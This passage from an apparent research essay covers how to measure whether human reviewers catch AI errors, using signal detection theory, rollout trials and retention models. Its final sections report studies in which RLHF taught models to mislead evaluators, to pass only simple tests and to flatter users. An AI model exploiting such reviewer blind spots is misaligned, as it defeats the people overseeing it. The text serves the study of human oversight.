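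More elaborate sensors did not help much. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses. Across all the silent-defect tasks, their eyes paused less often per minute when they resolved the defect than when they did not. But among the 16 people with one success and one failure, the pauses were more frequent in the successful task. Heart rate and breathing, measured with a watch, did not reliably separate success from failure.

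### Agreement between scorers

Software can record a flag, but a person has to judge whether an explanation matches the answer key and whether a repair is good enough, and scorers often disagree. In the coding-agent study, a second researcher coded about a quarter of the material on how participants had questioned and tested the agent's work, and agreed with the first 75% of the time (a kappa of 0.63). Deciding which stage each case reached takes further judgement, so a study should report agreement on that too.

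Bodart and colleagues measured agreement between two trained translators, who had helped develop the categories and who independently marked the 30 student texts. They agreed on 82% of the passages that deserved a mark. For passages that both had marked, they chose the same category 76% of the time (a kappa of 0.66). In 73 cases, one called a repair successful and the other called it unsuccessful, a distinction that a correction score depends on. Agreement was better for grammar and punctuation, where there is usually a rule to apply.

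The scorers missed errors as well. In 126 cases, only one of them recorded that a student had left an error in the text, and Bodart and colleagues attribute most such disagreements to lapses of concentration. A tester who plants the errors can prevent this by giving the scorers a list of them, so that they check for each one instead of searching the text. To find new errors that reviewers introduce, which won't be on the list, the scorers should compare each draft with the approved version, using software that highlights every change.

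The benefits office's answer key should include examples of acceptable and unacceptable repairs from the pilot group. Two scorers should mark every repair without knowing who made it, and a third person should settle their disagreements. The office should report agreement separately for locating and correcting, because a single figure could hide poor agreement on one of them.

The scorers also shouldn't know which test date a repair comes from. If they mark the first test in January and the second in December, they may become stricter in between, and Marta's score would then fall even if her repairs were just as good. Marking both sets together, in a mixed order, prevents this. The office has to keep the January repairs unmarked until December, or mark them again then.

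## Separating the ability to tell errors apart from the readiness to flag

A reviewer's hit rate depends both on how well she can spot errors and on how suspicious a draft has to look before she flags it. A reviewer who flags every draft has a perfect hit rate, while one who flags only when certain lets through errors she half suspected.

The share of drafts that a reviewer judges correctly is no better a measure. If 1% of drafts are faulty, a caseworker who approves everything is right 99% of the time.

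Signal detection theory gives separate scores for a person's ability to tell errors from correct outputs and their readiness to flag an output as wrong. Psychologists developed it in the 1950s for tasks such as hearing a faint tone against background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI systems and must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

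### Two curves and a threshold

The theory assumes that each draft gives the reviewer some evidence that something is wrong. Faulty drafts give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap because some errors are hard to notice and some correct drafts look odd. On a graph of this evidence, the clean drafts form a bell curve and the faulty drafts form another further to the right. The reviewer flags any draft whose evidence exceeds her threshold. Her hit rate is the share of the faulty curve beyond the threshold, and her false-alarm rate is the share of the clean curve beyond it.

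Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between the centres. A higher c means that the reviewer needs more evidence and flags fewer drafts. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but a tester can calculate both scores from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the usual formulas:

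d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A reviewer who flags 90% of faulty drafts and 90% of clean ones can't tell them apart, so her d′ is 0. When c is 0, a d′ of 1 means 69% hits and 31% false alarms, and a d′ of 2 means 84% hits and 16% false alarms. Some texts leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning, so researchers should state which version they use.

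### The same fall in hits with two different meanings

Suppose a third caseworker, Priya, catches 80% of planted errors and flags 10% of clean drafts. A year later, she catches only 60%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| A year later, more reluctant to flag | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| A year later, worse at telling drafts apart | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

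If her false alarms have fallen to 3%, she tells faulty drafts from clean ones as well as before, but she now needs more evidence before she flags one. If the office asked her to flag drafts she is unsure about, she could return to 80% hits and 10% false alarms without retraining. If her false alarms are still at 10%, she has lost sensitivity, and she could get back to 80% hits only by flagging about 24% of the clean drafts.

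The value of c also rises in the last row, from 0.22 to 0.51, although Priya flags clean drafts as often as before. This happens because c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves, and the midpoint moves when the curves move closer together. A higher c alone is weak evidence that a reviewer has become more cautious, so the tester should also look at the false-alarm rate.

Priya's d′ can fall even if she hasn't forgotten the rules. If she stops opening the files, she can't tell a wrong payment from a right one, though she could still recognise the error if she looked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poorly designed interfaces, too little time, and lapses in attention, motivation and training among the things that can stop people from detecting problems. Comparing her d′ in ordinary review with her d′ in an explicit search can help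 tell these causes apart.

Automated aids can affect both sensitivity and readiness to flag. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified screeners had an average sensitivity of 2.31 and novices 1.32. A diagnostic aid raised the overall average only from 1.81 to 1.91, and it clearly helped novices but not certified screeners. The aid had about twice as large an effect on readiness to flag (effect size 0.206) as on sensitivity (0.101). A researcher who looked only at hits could mistake part of the change in readiness to flag for a change in ability.

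Wrong advice can also lower sensitivity (d′). In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, d′ was highest when the aid was correct, lower without an aid, and lowest when the aid was wrong. A person who follows an aid that marks healthy tissue and leaves cancers unmarked will have more false alarms and fewer hits, so deference to an AI doesn't always appear as a higher c.

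### When the two curves have different widths

The formulas assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. This may not be true of planted errors, especially if the probe set mixes impossible dates with subtle mistakes in reasoning. The curve for faulty drafts would then be wider than the curve for clean ones, and d′ would change whenever the reviewer moved her threshold.

Suppose the faulty curve is one and a half times as wide as the clean one. If Priya started at 80% hits and 10% false alarms and only became more reluctant to flag, she would still catch 67% of errors when her false alarms reached 3%. Her d′ would rise from 2.12 to 2.32 even though her ability had not changed. If she caught 60% instead, as in the table, she would have lost some ability, but her d′ would barely have changed.

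To detect this problem, the tester needs more than one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. She can get them by asking reviewers to rate how sure they are that a draft is faulty, for example from 1 to 6. She first counts only the 6s as flags, then the 5s and 6s, and so on, which gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each cut-off. If she converts these rates with z and plots them against each other, the points should form a straight line with a slope of 1. If the slope is different, Gan and Gan recommend replacing d′ with an index that allows for unequal widths.

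The tester can also use the area under the curve of unconverted hit and false-alarm rates. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty draft gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen clean one, and it doesn't require bell curves.

If an old study recorded only whether people flagged each item, the safest comparisons are between dates with similar false-alarm rates. If the hit rate falls from 80% to 60% while the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, discrimination at that threshold has declined, whatever the shape of the ROC curves.

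### How precise one test is

In their first test, Marta caught 2 of 8 errors and flagged none of the 12 clean drafts, while Joe caught 7 errors and flagged one clean draft. The function z has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so the tester has to adjust Marta's false-alarm rate, for instance by counting half a false alarm. With that adjustment, Marta's d′ is 1.06 and Joe's is 2.53. The gap of 1.47 has a standard error (the typical amount by which luck shifts a result) of about 1.1, so the test was too short to show that Joe is better at telling flawed drafts from clean ones.

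Gan and Gan calculate the precision of a larger test for reviewers who catch 50% of errors with 5% false alarms, a d′ of 1.645. With 100 faulty and 100 clean items, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. Adding 300 clean items lowers it to about 0.16. Adding 300 faulty items instead lowers it only to about 0.22, because most of the uncertainty comes from the clean items when false alarms are rare. If Priya flagged 3 of 100 clean drafts and 60 of 100 faulty ones, her d′ would be 2.13. One more false alarm would lower it to 2.00, and one fewer would raise it to 2.31.

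Even in this larger test, with 100 faulty and 100 clean drafts on each date, Priya's drop in sensitivity from 2.12 to 1.53 would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, because the drop has a standard error of about 0.31.

Whether reviewers can get through that many items depends on the work. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists each checked 200 images of filled prescriptions in one visit. Half of the checks came with AI help, and 24 of every 100 prescriptions contained the wrong medicine. A test with 24 faulty and 76 clean items would have a standard error of about 0.35 at Gan and Gan's hit and false-alarm rates. A doctor who spent four minutes on each clinical note would need more than 13 hours to check 200.

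For long documents, group averages are more realistic than individual scores. In the clinic's test with 16 faulty and 24 clean notes, a doctor with 70% hits and 10% false alarms would have a d′ of about 1.8, with a standard error of nearly 0.5. If the clinic averaged the scores of 30 such doctors, the standard error due to luck would be only about 0.09. These formulas are rough for such short tests, and some doctors' scores will need the adjustment for rates of 0% or 100%.

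### What an automated checker adds

Many reviewers work with a second tool that checks the AI's output and warns them about possible errors, so their score combines their own ability with the tool's. Gan and Gan separate the two by testing the same people with and without the checker and comparing the squares of their d′ scores.

They square d′ because the squares add when the two sources of evidence are independent. The same rule applies to repeated measurements. Averaging four independent readings of equal quality halves the noise of a single reading, so d′ doubles and d′² quadruples.

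Gan and Gan illustrate the calculation with an invented organisation whose reviewers have a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| | Hits | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checker | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| With the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |

The difference between the squares, 6.25, is the checker's contribution. The remaining 2.71 is what the reviewers can do without it. Of that, people without training in the task could achieve 0.25, and the other 2.46 comes from the reviewers' expertise. The organisation can compare these numbers with a target. To catch 90% of errors without the checker and keep false alarms at 5%, reviewers would need a d′ of 2.93, or 8.56 when squared.

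Squaring magnifies the uncertainty. With 100 faulty and 100 clean items, the 2.71 has a standard error of about 0.8, small enough to show that these reviewers are far below the target. If both tests had that many items, the standard error of the checker's contribution would be about 1.8.

The calculation holds only if the reviewer and the checker provide independent evidence. If both rely on the same outdated list of appeal deadlines, they will miss the same errors, and the checker will add less than its accuracy suggests. The organisation can test for this by scoring the checker alone on the same items. Suppose the checker's d′² is 6.25, as the model predicts, but reviewers who use it also score 6.25 instead of 8.96. They would then catch about 80% of errors instead of 91%, and as a group they would do no better than the checker alone.

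Gan and Gan point out that overlapping evidence and deference to the checker can both cause such a shortfall, and its size doesn't show how much each contributes. A checker that reports only "pass" or "fail" may also cause part of it, because the reviewer never learns how close the decision was. If people and the checker together score higher than the sum of the squares predicts, they complement each other in a way the simple model leaves out.

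### Assistance that makes human errors more like the model's

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how assistance changes people's ability to correct a model. Its 416 raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts, spotting deception by AI models and deciding whether an AI agent's plan was safe.

Some raters worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, with a short reason for each. A third group used Google's Gemini, which divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers for which its confidence was high. For each item, Shi and colleagues took the most common answer among three raters.

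| Accuracy of the combined human answer | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| All items, answers suggested by Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All items, task divided up by Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people did better on the items that the models got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. But human review is most useful on the items that the model gets wrong. People correctly answered about 500 of the items that Sonnet got wrong when they worked without assistance, but only about 280 when they saw Sonnet's suggestions. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed this loss.

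Raters often missed the right answer even when it was among the suggestions. In a set of tasks on deception, when the answer Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another of its three suggestions was right, raters who picked one of the three chose the right one only 11% of the time. The suggestions appeared in random order, and raters couldn't see which one Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't simply following its ranking.

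The results for AI agents' plans resemble Priya's greater reluctance to flag. Raters correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans without assistance, 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini, while their accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance. Since both hits and false alarms fell, raters may have become less willing to call a plan unsafe, rather than less able to tell safe plans from unsafe ones. Only 11 people gave the unassisted answers on these plans.

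Shi and colleagues call all of these observational comparisons. They collected each condition in a separate study, and their records don't establish that they assigned raters at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also classified items by the answers the models gave when working alone, which sometimes differed from the advice raters saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web when working alone but not when assisting people.

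As in the mammography experiment, the fall in accuracy on the models' errors is an immediate effect of working with assistance. It is not evidence of deskilling, because the raters may have been as capable as before once the assistance was gone.

The results also suggest that people and automated checkers may not provide independent evidence. Even without assistance, human and model errors correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. With assistance, human errors overlapped more with the model's, so an organisation that added up separate scores for people and an AI checker could overestimate how well they perform together.

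### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

Researchers who study AI advice avoid misleading averages in a similar way. They measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. When the AI's output is a draft for approval, over-reliance is a miss and under-reliance is a false alarm.

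Simpler measures can't separate the ability to tell errors from correct answers from the readiness to flag answers as wrong. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers often record how often people accept advice, or how often they switch to it from their own answer. Someone who switches only to wrong suggestions could get the same score as someone who switches only to right ones.

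If people answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards, researchers can sort the cases where exactly one of them, the person or the AI, was right at first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives these names to the outcomes:

| First answer and advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
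| Person wrong, AI right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues turned these outcomes into two scores, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) also uses. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the first row where the person keeps the right answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the second row where the person switches to the right answer. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, the physicians' relative self-reliance was 64.6%.

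How often people reject wrong advice can be misleading unless we also know how often they accept correct advice, and vice versa. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When people had the correct answer and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 80% of cases. But when their answer was wrong and the advice was correct, they switched in only 34% of cases and kept their wrong answer in the other 66%.

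If rejecting the advice counts as a flag, these figures give a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 66%, so d′ is only about 0.43 and c is −0.63. This rough calculation uses averages, but it agrees with Berger and colleagues' own model. They conclude that people can't distinguish right advice from wrong well enough and also rely on advice too little.

Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. The second person sided against the AI in 47% of cases when it was wrong and 29% when it was right, which gives a d′ of about 0.48, hardly better than 0.43. But c was now 0.31, so the AI's answer was kept more often. The AI was right in most of the disagreements, and the final decisions were more accurate, although more of the AI's errors got through.

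An explanation can also change how much people rely on advice without improving their judgement of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7% of cases) than without them (40.0%), and there was no sign that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

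Relative self-reliance can miss deskilling because it covers only the cases where the person's first answer was right. Suppose the AI gives Marta wrong advice in 100 cases. Her first answer is right in 80 of them, and she keeps it in 64. A year later, in another 100 such cases, her first answer is right in only 40, and she keeps it in 32. Her relative self-reliance is 80% both times, although she now resists half as many of the AI's mistakes. A study that uses this score over time should also report how often people's first answers were right.

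## Repeating the test over months of AI use

The office needs more than two tests to attribute a fall in Marta's score to the AI. The first test has to take place before she starts using the AI at work. The office can get this baseline by asking caseworkers who still write their own letters to review a set of AI drafts. They should practise on some unscored drafts first, because the first few will look unfamiliar and would make the baseline too low.

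The office should fix the dates of the retests in advance. If it tests people after a run of complaints, some of them will be performing worse than usual, and they will probably do better on the next test even if their skill has not improved.

A study that repeats the test also needs a comparison group that starts using the AI later or uses it less. The Polish colonoscopy study had none. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, it compared 19 doctors' unaided procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced with those in the three months after, so the season or a change in the mix of patients might explain the fall.

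Finally, the office needs records of how much checking people still do without help. If Marta writes ten letters a week by hand and a colleague writes none, they have had different amounts of practice even if they got the AI on the same day. Organisations often lack these records. Gan and Gan give the example of the US aviation regulator, which in 2013 encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, a government auditor found that the regulator could not say how often pilots did so.

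### A rollout in random order

Gan and Gan propose a stepped-wedge trial, in which every team eventually gets the tool, in a random order chosen by the researcher. The table shows how long each group of teams would have had the tool at each test if the benefits office ran such a trial.

| | January | April | July | October | January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | None | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
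| Group 2 | None | None | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Group 3 | None | None | None | 3 months | 6 months |
| Group 4 | None | None | None | None | 3 months |

The share of teams with the tool rises through the year, so anything else that changes during the year could look like an effect of the tool. If the appeal rules become more complicated in June, for example, everyone may miss more errors in July. The researcher therefore controls for calendar time by comparing groups on the same date. Group 1 should do worse than group 4 in July only if the tool made a difference.

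The tool in Gan and Gan's proposal is an automated checker. At the benefits office, it might be software that compares each AI draft with the applicant's file and highlights mismatches. Everyone takes the tests with the checker switched off. To learn whether people defer to the checker, a researcher has to add a test under ordinary conditions.

Teams that share a room should get the tool at the same time. If only one team had it, the others might ask to borrow it or copy that team's habits.

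Gan and Gan add a training programme and randomise it separately from the tool. Half of the teams in each group might spend an hour a week checking drafts without the tool and hearing which errors they missed. If detection falls in teams with only the tool but not in teams that also get the training, lost practice is the likely cause. Teams that get the training before they get the tool show whether training raises everyone's scores.

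If the training failed, the result would be harder to interpret. An hour of exercises may teach less than an hour of the work it replaces, so Gan and Gan want the study to measure what people learned as well as the hours they trained. If scores stay steady even though people practise less, the skill may not fade much in that job.

### When the loss builds up slowly

The usual analysis of a stepped-wedge trial assumes that a tool's full effect appears at once and stays constant, but skill loss would probably build up over months. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* that in such cases the usual analysis estimates a weighted sum of the effects after each length of exposure, and that some of the weights can be negative.

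For a trial with four groups and five test dates, their formula gives weights of 0.90, 0.30, −0.05 and −0.15 to the effects after one, two, three and four periods of use. These weights assume that lasting differences between teams account for half of the variation in team averages. Suppose the tool lowers the hit rate by 2 points in each period, so that people are 8 points worse after four. The usual analysis would show a loss of only 1.5 points. If the hit rate stayed the same for two periods, then was 10 points lower after three and 20 points lower after four, the analysis would show a gain of 3.5 points.

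The researcher can avoid this by estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure, but she then needs many more people. In *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials*, Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2025) calculated how many people would be needed for a trial with six groups and a very small effect. Measuring the effect after one period would take about 100 people per team on each test date, while measuring it after six periods would take nearly 800, because every group uses the tool for at least one period but only one group uses it for six. A larger effect would require far fewer people, but the imbalance is awkward for research on deskilling, where the long-term effect matters most.

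Extra test dates help most if they come before anyone has the tool. In the same calculations, adding dates at the end helped surprisingly little, so an office that can add one more test should hold it before the rollout.

Updates to the tool may make its effect depend on the date as well as on how long people have used it. In *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, Lee (2024) found that an analysis designed for one of these patterns can give an estimate with the wrong sign when the effect follows the other. The office should at least record the date of every update.

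### The retention equation

Gan and Gan describe the change from one test to the next with a simple equation:

next score = q × current score + what practice and training add

The score is a reviewer's d′² without the checker, minus the d′² that untrained people would achieve. The survival rate, q, is the share of the score left after one period. Gan and Gan use a q of 0.85 in their main example, so people lose 15% of their score in each period without practice. The table shows what would happen to the invented reviewers in their checker example, who start at 2.46, if they stopped practising and kept their false alarms at 5%.

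| Periods without practice | Score | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.46 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.09 | 45% |
| 2 | 1.78 | 41% |
| 4 | 1.28 | 34% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 25% |

To stay at 2.46, the reviewers would need to gain 0.37 from practice and training in every period. Gan and Gan chose 0.85 as an illustration, so nobody knows whether a period in this table is closer to a month or a year.

To estimate q from real scores, a researcher would test many reviewers twice and fit a line that predicts the second score from the first score and each person's recorded practice and training. The slope for the first score is q if the tests are one period apart, and the other slopes show how much each hour of practice or training adds. If the tests are several periods apart, the slope for the first score is q raised to the number of periods, so a q of 0.85 would give a slope of 0.52 over four periods.

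The equation assumes that people lose the same fraction of their skill in every period. The study should include at least three test dates to check this, especially since Wang's review of workplace skills found no clear linear relationship between skill loss and time without practice.

### Why luck makes forgetting look faster

Some of the reviewers with the highest first scores were lucky, so their second scores will tend to be closer to the average even if they have forgotten nothing. This makes the link between the two scores look weaker than it is, and the researcher's estimate of q is therefore too low.

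The error can be large. Suppose reviewers' true scores have a variance of 0.64 and luck adds another 0.64, about what Gan and Gan's test of 100 faulty and 100 clean items would produce. Only half of the variation in first scores then reflects true differences between reviewers, so the slope falls by half, from 0.85 to about 0.43. The researcher would conclude that people lose more than half of their skill in each period, when they actually lose 15%.

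Gan and Gan correct this by splitting the first test into two halves, each with its own faulty and clean items. Lucky guesses on one half don't make lucky guesses on the other more likely. The researcher uses the second-half score to predict both the later test score and the first-half score. In this example, the slopes would be 0.28 and 0.33, respectively. Luck weakens both slopes by the same factor, so dividing 0.28 by 0.33 cancels its effect and gives 0.85. Statisticians call this using the second half as an instrument for the first.

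The correction works only for luck that differs between the halves. If Marta slept badly, she will do worse on both, so it would be better to give the two halves on different days. The corrected estimate is also still noisy, so a small study could get a value of q that indicates anything from rapid forgetting to none.

### How many people a study needs

Gan and Gan's reviewers lose 0.37 in d′² in one period. A single test of 200 items measures d′² with a standard error of about 0.8, so the difference between two tests has a standard error of about 1.1. Even if every reviewer lost 0.37, more than a third would score higher on the second test. The office would need a test with thousands of items to detect a loss that small in one person.

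Gan and Gan suggest longer intervals, more items, or pooling results across people. Rough calculations from their figures indicate that longer intervals would reduce the number of reviewers needed. For an 80% chance of detecting the loss after one period, a study would need about 150 reviewers with the tool and 150 without it. After four periods without practice, the loss would be 1.18, and about 15 reviewers in each group would be enough.

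These numbers are minimums because they account only for chance variation in test scores. People also lose skill at different rates, and the trial randomises whole teams, whose members may resemble one another. Tests that use longer documents need even more participants. The clinic's test of 40 notes would measure d′² with a standard error of about 1.8, so the same comparison would need roughly five times as many doctors.

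### When the tests themselves change the scores

People who see the same items twice may remember the answers. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed 110 people 40 videos from one collection, half real and half deepfakes, and told them the right answer after each judgement. The participants then judged the same 40 videos in a new order. They did the same with 40 videos from a second collection.

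Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on the first collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the second. The gains came mainly from catching more fakes, and the rate of false alarms stayed the same. A tester who looked only at d′ would therefore conclude that ability had improved, although the participants may have learned nothing that would help with a new video. Hashmi and colleagues always combined repetition with feedback, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed.

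New items don't fully solve the problem, because taking a test also gives people practice. In the coding-agent study, Dissanayake and colleagues used different tasks in the two rounds, and participants still did much better in the second.

A comparison group that takes the same tests will remove the practice effect if both groups gain equally from taking them. But caseworkers who now rely on a checker may gain more, because the tests could be the only time they work without it, whereas caseworkers who don't yet have the checker practise every day. The tests might then replace some of the practice that the first group has lost, and the study would underestimate the decline in their skill.

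The office can measure how much repeated testing itself improves scores by testing some people only once. It randomly chooses a quarter of the caseworkers who get the checker and doesn't test them until the end of the year. If they catch 50% of the planted errors and those who took every test catch 60%, the earlier tests probably added about 10 percentage points. The people tested once have no baseline, but random selection makes it likely that they started out much like the rest.

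To avoid repeating items over five dates, the office needs five matched versions of the test, with a fifth of the caseworkers taking each version on each date. A few anchor items of fixed, known difficulty can help link the versions.

The office can keep the mix of error types constant but vary where each error appears and how it arises, so that caseworkers don't learn where to look. For example, a deadline could be counted from the wrong date in one version and taken from an old rule in the next. The office should replace any item that staff have discussed with each other.

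Feedback can also make reviewers more suspicious. If Marta learns in January that the office planted eight errors, she may flag anything slightly odd in April, which would raise both her hits and her false alarms. The office should withhold detailed feedback until after the last test if it can, and otherwise give both groups the same information at the same time.

### People who leave

Long studies lose participants quickly. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI, 1,107 people completed the first of five daily sessions and 999 completed all five, a loss of nearly 10%.

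Losing participants between tests matters if those who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose 20 caseworkers catch 70% of errors and another 10 catch 40%, so the average is 60%. If six of those 10 leave, the average rises to 65% although nobody has improved.

Comparing each person with her own earlier score avoids that mistake. But it doesn't help if the people whose checking declined most have left, perhaps because they had grown bored with the job. The office should compare the early scores of people who left and people who stayed, and ask people to take a final test before they leave.

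Turnover complicates a study of how AI use affects individuals, but an organisation that wants to know whether its staff can still catch errors has to include it. In Gan and Gan's equation, departures of trained staff lower the survival rate and experienced recruits add to the score. An office could therefore lose skill through turnover even if no individual caseworker became less skilled.

### Studies that have come close

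Nobody appears to have published a study that planted errors in an AI assistant's output and retested the same reviewers over weeks or months. Trial registries may list one that is under way.

Some longer studies have asked related questions without such a test. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people's use of AI over three waves and interpreted the results as an erosion of their ability to verify answers. But it relied on how confident people felt about verifying answers, which is a poor guide to how many errors they catch.

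*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) followed the introduction of AI in radiation oncology and reported that staff got worse at planning treatments by hand and checking their quality. The evidence was staff accounts and an informal exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists, who plan radiation doses, made a plan without AI.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) studied colonoscopy for three years at one centre, with the AI aid in half of the examination rooms and patients divided equally between the rooms. This is a much better comparison than one between results before and after AI was introduced, but like the Polish study, it measured how often doctors found growths, not whether they noticed the AI's errors.

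The closest completed study tested whether people could spot fabricated news. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, held sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each, participants judged whether four pairs of headlines and images were real, then discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer. Afterwards they judged four new pairs alone. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67.

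On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the decline was on fabricated items, where accuracy trended down by about 26 points over the four weeks. Accuracy on real items would have risen if participants had simply become more reluctant to call something fake, but it barely changed.

A lasting loss of skill should also appear at the start of a session, before people talk to the chatbot. The decline at that point was only 6.8 points and not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot explains at least part of the larger decline. Their headline claim that AI "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

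The study also had no group that did the same sessions without the chatbot. Such a group would have helped to rule out the possibility that participants were bored by week 4 or that the later items were harder. The fabrications were AI-generated news, not mistakes in the chatbot's own answers, so the study doesn't show whether people who use an assistant for a month get worse at catching its errors.

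## Telling reviewer decline from AI errors that are harder to spot

Suppose the caseworkers at the benefits office caught 73% of planted errors one January and 50% the next. Between the two tests, the supplier replaced the AI model that drafts the letters. The tester based the second test on the new model's mistakes so that the test still resembled the caseworkers' real work. The caseworkers may have become worse at checking, the errors may have become harder to spot, or both.

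Reusing the old errors would have shown the tester whether the caseworkers had changed, but not whether they can catch the errors they now face. She needs to put old and new errors in the same test and include some reviewers who haven't been using the AI.

### How errors become harder

Developers hear mostly about the mistakes that users notice, so they tend to fix the errors that are easy to spot first. Suppose Marta catches 90% of easy errors and 40% of hard ones. If the old model made 60 easy errors and 40 hard ones, she caught 70 of the 100. If the new model makes only 10 of the easy errors but all 40 of the hard ones, she will catch 25 of the 50. Her hit rate falls from 70% to 50% even though she is as good at catching each kind of error as she was before.

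Developers don't remove every easy error, though. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty questions from a set of simple tests and checked every remaining mistake by hand. Almost every leading model of the time still made mistakes on almost every test.

Fluent writing can hide errors too. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), legal experts marked AI answers to a qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The answers averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning, and the experts remarked that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Neither study compared older and newer models, so they don't show that errors are getting harder to spot.

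Length matters as well. Shi and colleagues write that each new generation of models gives people longer and more complex outputs to evaluate. If the letters double in length and Marta still has three minutes for each, she has half as much time per sentence.

The most worrying possibility is the feedback loop Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which training favours errors that people miss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. A convincing wrong answer may therefore score well, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues also found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.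 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model excessively flattering.

### The same people before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. The study used two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote Python programs. For each task, people judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which version had produced each output.

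For the questions about passages, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and they could see the passage. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

Wen and colleagues trained one version of the question-answering model on judgements from a similar task and another on general user preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with simple tests.

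| | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on similar judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, trained on general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call the last column the false positive rate because they count an approval as a positive. In the scoring scheme used above, approving a wrong output is a miss. To make the comparison fair, the column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

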